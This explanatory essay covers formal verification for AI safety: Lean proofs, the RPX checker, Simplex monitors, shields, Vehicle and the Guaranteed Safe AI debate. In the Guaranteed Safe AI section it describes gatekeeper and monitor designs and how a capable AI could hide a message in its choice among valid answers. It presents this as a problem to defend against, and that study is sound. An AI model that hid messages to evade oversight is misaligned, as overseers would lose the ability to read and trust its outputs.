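An AI system can also search for mathematical proofs by any method, because the proof assistant Lean rejects every invalid step. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company fully formulated its results in Lean. A month later, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers written by AI. About 45 percent came with Lean code, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

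Even running the checker can be hard. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the blog's author to examine the 13 million lines of code. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone required a, b and c to be positive and n to be a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a proof that Fermat knew, and the theorem would cover only a quarter of the exponents.

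Something similar happened with OpenAI's papers. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could wrongly conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

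A Lean expert can usually check a short statement against the paper, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author writes that the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If one group were defined incorrectly, the real group would normally be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

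### Checking a rewritten optimisation problem

AI agents can also rewrite an optimisation problem to try to make a solver finish sooner. The solver may also finish sooner if an agent drops a constraint by mistake, because the new problem is easier. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for rewritten mixed-integer programs, which have linear constraints and some whole-number variables.

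RPX accepts a rewrite only if a certificate proves that every solution of the original problem can be converted into a solution of the new one that costs no more, and vice versa. The two problems therefore have the same minimum cost. Their solutions can differ, so an agent can remove wasteful ones.

In the paper's example, a company can send q = 0, 1 or 2 units through two links in a row. Opening the links costs 1 and 2, and each unit earns 2. With a and b equal to 1 for an open link and 0 for a closed one, the company minimises

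a + 2b − 2q, where q ≤ 2a and q ≤ 2b.

An agent notices that opening only one link is pointless and replaces a and b with a single variable z:

3z − 2q, where q ≤ 2z.

To convert an original solution, keep q and set z to 0 if q is 0, and to 1 otherwise. If q is at least 1, both a and b must be at least 1/2, and since they are whole numbers, both equal 1, so the cost stays the same. If q is 0, the new cost is 0, and the old cost can't have been lower. To convert back, set a and b equal to z. The minimum is −1 in both problems, with both links open and two units sent. If the agent had written 2z instead of 3z, the new minimum would be −2. No original solution has a cost that low, so no valid certificate could exist.

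Bai and colleagues tested RPX on agent-written versions of all 240 problems in a standard benchmark collection, and it certified every one. The median time to read and check a certificate was 0.312 seconds, and the longest was 57.8 seconds. In the largest problem, the agent had cut the number of non-zero coefficients from 27.3 million to 138,331, and RPX checked the change in 10.1 seconds. The certificates can be large, and one took up more than a gigabyte.

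The 240 successes show that RPX's rules cover many kinds of change. They don't measure how often agents rewrite problems correctly, because the team chose which rewrites to test before the certificates existed. Nobody has proved RPX correct, although it has fewer than 4,000 lines of code. The evidence for its correctness comes from tests, in which it rejected all 12,544 deliberately invalid certificates and all 240 certificates that the team paired with the wrong problem.

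RPX compares two formal problems but can't compare either with the company's needs. Suppose the second link really costs 20, but someone typed 2. Sending two units would lose the company 17, so it would do better to send nothing. RPX would still accept the agent's rewrite, because both versions contain the same mistake.

### A monitor that can take over

A moving car always needs a next action, so its controller can't discard a bad one and wait for another, as a mathematician can with a failed proof. Runtime assurance therefore pairs an unproved controller with a simple backup and a monitor that switches between them. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. One of Sha's examples is the Boeing 777, which had a new, highly optimised main flight controller and a backup that used control laws from the older 747.

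Suppose a neural network chooses a car's acceleration every tenth of a second, and a radar measures the distance d to the nearest stationary obstacle. The backup simply brakes until the car stops. With the dry-road brakes assumed earlier (half a second's delay, then 7 metres per second lost every second), stopping from a speed of v metres per second takes

0.5v + v²/14

metres, or 21 metres at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h).

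Before each action, the monitor calculates the speed and distance a tenth of a second later. It allows the action only if the car could still stop from there, and otherwise it applies the brakes. At 14 metres per second, it makes these decisions:

| Distance now | Network's proposal | Distance after 0.1 s | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 m | speed up by 2 m/s² | 21.09 m | 21.50 m | brake |
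| 22.5 m | keep the same speed | 21.10 m | 21.00 m | allow |
| 21.1 m | keep the same speed | 19.70 m | 21.00 m | brake |

The proof uses the invariant that the car always has enough room to stop. If this is true at the start, every action the monitor allows keeps it true. When the monitor rejects an action and brakes, the car therefore still has room to stop before the obstacle. The proof holds for any network, even one that outputs random numbers.

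Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a similar design called black-box Simplex. The monitor only has to establish, over a couple of steps, that the backup could still recover, so the design requires no proof that the main controller is safe over a whole journey.

A valid proof about the monitor applies only where the monitor's model of the world is right, so engineers still have to test that model. On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. If the monitor uses the dry-road figure of 7 and starts braking at 21.1 metres, the car covers 7 metres before the brakes respond and hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h.

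The engineers could have the monitor always assume a wet road, which would raise the stopping distance to 31.5 metres. To cover ice, where the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, the monitor would have to keep 105 metres clear, and the car would be almost useless in town. Measuring the grip of the road would be better, but the proof would then depend on that measurement.

The monitor also has to detect the obstacle. If it relied on the pedestrian detector, it would miss the same people. A radar avoids some of this dependence but also makes mistakes. If someone steps out 15 metres ahead, the invariant is false from the start, so the proof doesn't cover what happens next.

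Finally, the system needs a safe fallback. A car can usually stop, although stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup must be able to fly and land it. Proving such a backup correct can be a large project in itself.

### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. It makes many mistakes early on, so it may need protection during training as well as in use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues automatically construct a monitor, called a shield, from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action the learner has chosen.

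Suppose a car moves along a row of squares towards a wall, at up to 3 squares per step. Before each move, it can change its speed by at most 1. To build the shield, a program first marks every situation in which the car must crash on its next move. These are speeds 2 and 3 with no free squares left, and speed 3 with one free square left.

The program then marks any situation in which every possible move leads to a crash or to a marked situation. At speed 3 with two free squares, the car can avoid an immediate crash only by slowing to 2. That takes it right up to the wall at speed 2, a situation the program has already marked, so the program marks the earlier situation too. Another round marks nothing new. The shield now blocks every move into a marked situation, and a car that starts in an unmarked one never hits the wall.

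In Alshiekh and colleagues' simulated tasks, shielded learners followed the safety rules from the start of training, and some also learned faster. But each quantity added to the model multiplies the number of situations, so the model has to be simple. If the real car sometimes slides an extra square but the model leaves this out, the shield will allow moves that lead to a crash.

### Joining a proof about a network to a proof about a program

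A monitor may have to intervene so often that the system becomes useless. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by proving that the network itself behaves well enough. They then need one tool to verify the network and another to reason about the surrounding program. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the difficulty of connecting the two proofs the "embedding gap".

Their example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. At each time step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line, and a small neural network uses the current and previous readings to correct the car's sideways speed. The aim is to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 per step and the sensor is off by at most 0.25 metres.

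The whole proof depends on one property of the network. If the last two readings are p and then x, the car has moved x − p. If it did the same again, the next reading would be 2x − p. The network's correction c has to bring this prediction close to the centre. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the property requires

−1.25 < c + 2x − p < 1.25.

This is enough to keep the car on the road. A change in the wind can move the car up to 1 metre from its predicted position. The sensor error in x counts twice and the error in p once, which adds up to 0.75 metres. The car's real position is therefore less than 1.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 3 metres from the centre, so it is still on the road. The next reading is less than 3.25 metres from the centre, and the same argument applies again. Daggitt and colleagues proved this part in Agda, a proof assistant.

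The network, however, doesn't receive metres. Networks learn best from numbers in a standard range, so the program converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 into a number between 0 and 1. If x₀ is the converted current reading and x₁ the previous one, then x = 8x₀ − 4 and p = 8x₁ − 4. The same property becomes

2.75 < c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25

for x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. A neural network verifier can check this version, but an engineer who knows about cars would struggle to recognise it. If people write the two versions separately, a slip in the arithmetic can leave them with two valid proofs about different properties.

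Engineers write the property once, in metres, in a language called Vehicle. Its compiler translates the property into queries for the verifier Marabou and into Agda code for the proof about the car. It also produces a training objective that penalises the network for violating the property, because networks often fail to learn such properties from data alone.

The example is deliberately simple, and the formula c = p − 2x satisfies the property exactly without a neural network. On harder problems, the method depends on how large a network the verifier can handle and on whether Vehicle's compiler translates correctly. It also needs a property that people can write down, so it can't help with recognising pedestrians. Only measurements can show whether the sensor's error stays below 0.25 metres.

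### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending these methods to much more capable AI through a family of designs with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings and what remains uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in that model.

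The three parts correspond to the environment, property and verifier in the work of Seshia and colleagues, and Seshia is a co-author of the proposal. The AI can be a huge neural network that nobody understands. Ammann explains that it would not act on the world directly. A gatekeeper would let through only outputs that satisfy the specification, and a monitor would compare the world model with incoming data. If the model and the data did not match, a trusted backup would take over.

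When several answers are correct, a capable AI might also cause trouble through which one it chooses, for instance by hiding a message in the choice. If 1,000 rotas satisfy all of a ward's rules, choosing one of them can convey about 10 bits of information. Ammann suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. If this is too strict, the designers could instead limit how many bits the choice can convey.

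### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious threats from AI involve biology, people and society. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the design of a computer that helped it land, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

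Dickson also doubts that anyone can prove a DNA sequence harmless. Predicting exactly what a new virus does would mean simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact as long as it errs on the safe side, like a monitor designed as if the road were always wet. To rule out infection, one could check whether any of the virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell through any protein on the cell's surface. Requiring this check would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the check is too hard at present. In a comment on Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, suggests a simpler rule that would restrict a DNA synthesis machine to sequences on an approved list. That rule is easy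 to specify, but the safety of the list depends on the experts who write it.

Critics and supporters also disagree about the strength of the guarantee. Dickson describes supporters as hoping for failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe answers that the specification can contain probabilities, so a proof might show only that the risk of harm is below some limit. This makes the proposal more realistic, but the limit depends on the probabilities in the world model, which have to come from data or expert judgement.

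A reader's comment under Dickson's essay raises what seems to me the harder problem, even for software, where engineers can describe everything exactly. Engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is far harder to prove that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database by sending a series of innocent-looking requests. The specification for that proof would have to cover every system the program might reach.

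In the same discussion, Omohundro proposes designing the surrounding systems so that engineers can verify them too. If engineers had proved that no request could corrupt the database, the program's proof would not need to mention it. This could work for new infrastructure, but replacing old systems would take a long time, and Omohundro expects the transition to be very difficult.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, accuses supporters of changing the scope of their claims. He says they argue for feasibility using closed, well-understood domains that exclude natural language, but argue for importance by saying that near-future AI in general needs rigorous guarantees. He also called the proposal "vaporware", and another commenter replied that the paper was less than a year old.

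The complaint about scope is largely fair. Ammann recommends the approach for uses such as electrical grids and supply chains, and says it is unsuitable for making chatbots safe. But Ammann also presents it as a way to use AI that may be able to exploit human psychology, and another commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that forbids such exploitation. Restricting the AI to narrow tasks with checkable answers avoids the question, but gives up much of what people want from general AI.

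Two theoretical papers suggest broader limits. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) defines a safe system as one that never makes a false claim and general AI as a system that always matches or exceeds human ability. It proves that safety, trust and general AI are incompatible under these strict definitions. But a system that sometimes answers "unknown" could still be very useful, as constraint solvers are. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* reports that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. However, so are many problems that solvers handle every day.

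### What the British programme has done

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British research funder ARIA. Dalrymple set it up to show that advanced AI could work in places like power grids under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that governments and companies would then agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to fund a team that would train specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the abilities needed anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went to software tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

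ARIA later cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. Existing projects continued, including one on medicine supply chains. Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

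The programme now aims to have large groups of AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. An earlier American programme, HACMS, produced verified software that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But people had to do most of the proof work by hand, and the effort grew quickly with the size of the system.

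ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists research on the original problem, including work by two of Vehicle's developers on the logic of verified machine learning. The revised plan keeps the design with a main controller, a monitor and a backup as a later goal. The programme ends in 2027, and its immediate emphasis has moved from guaranteeing what an AI will do to checking the software it writes. In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds had welcomed that use of AI but said it was no substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann supports it on the grounds that AI is making cyberattacks easier, so society needs software that can withstand them.
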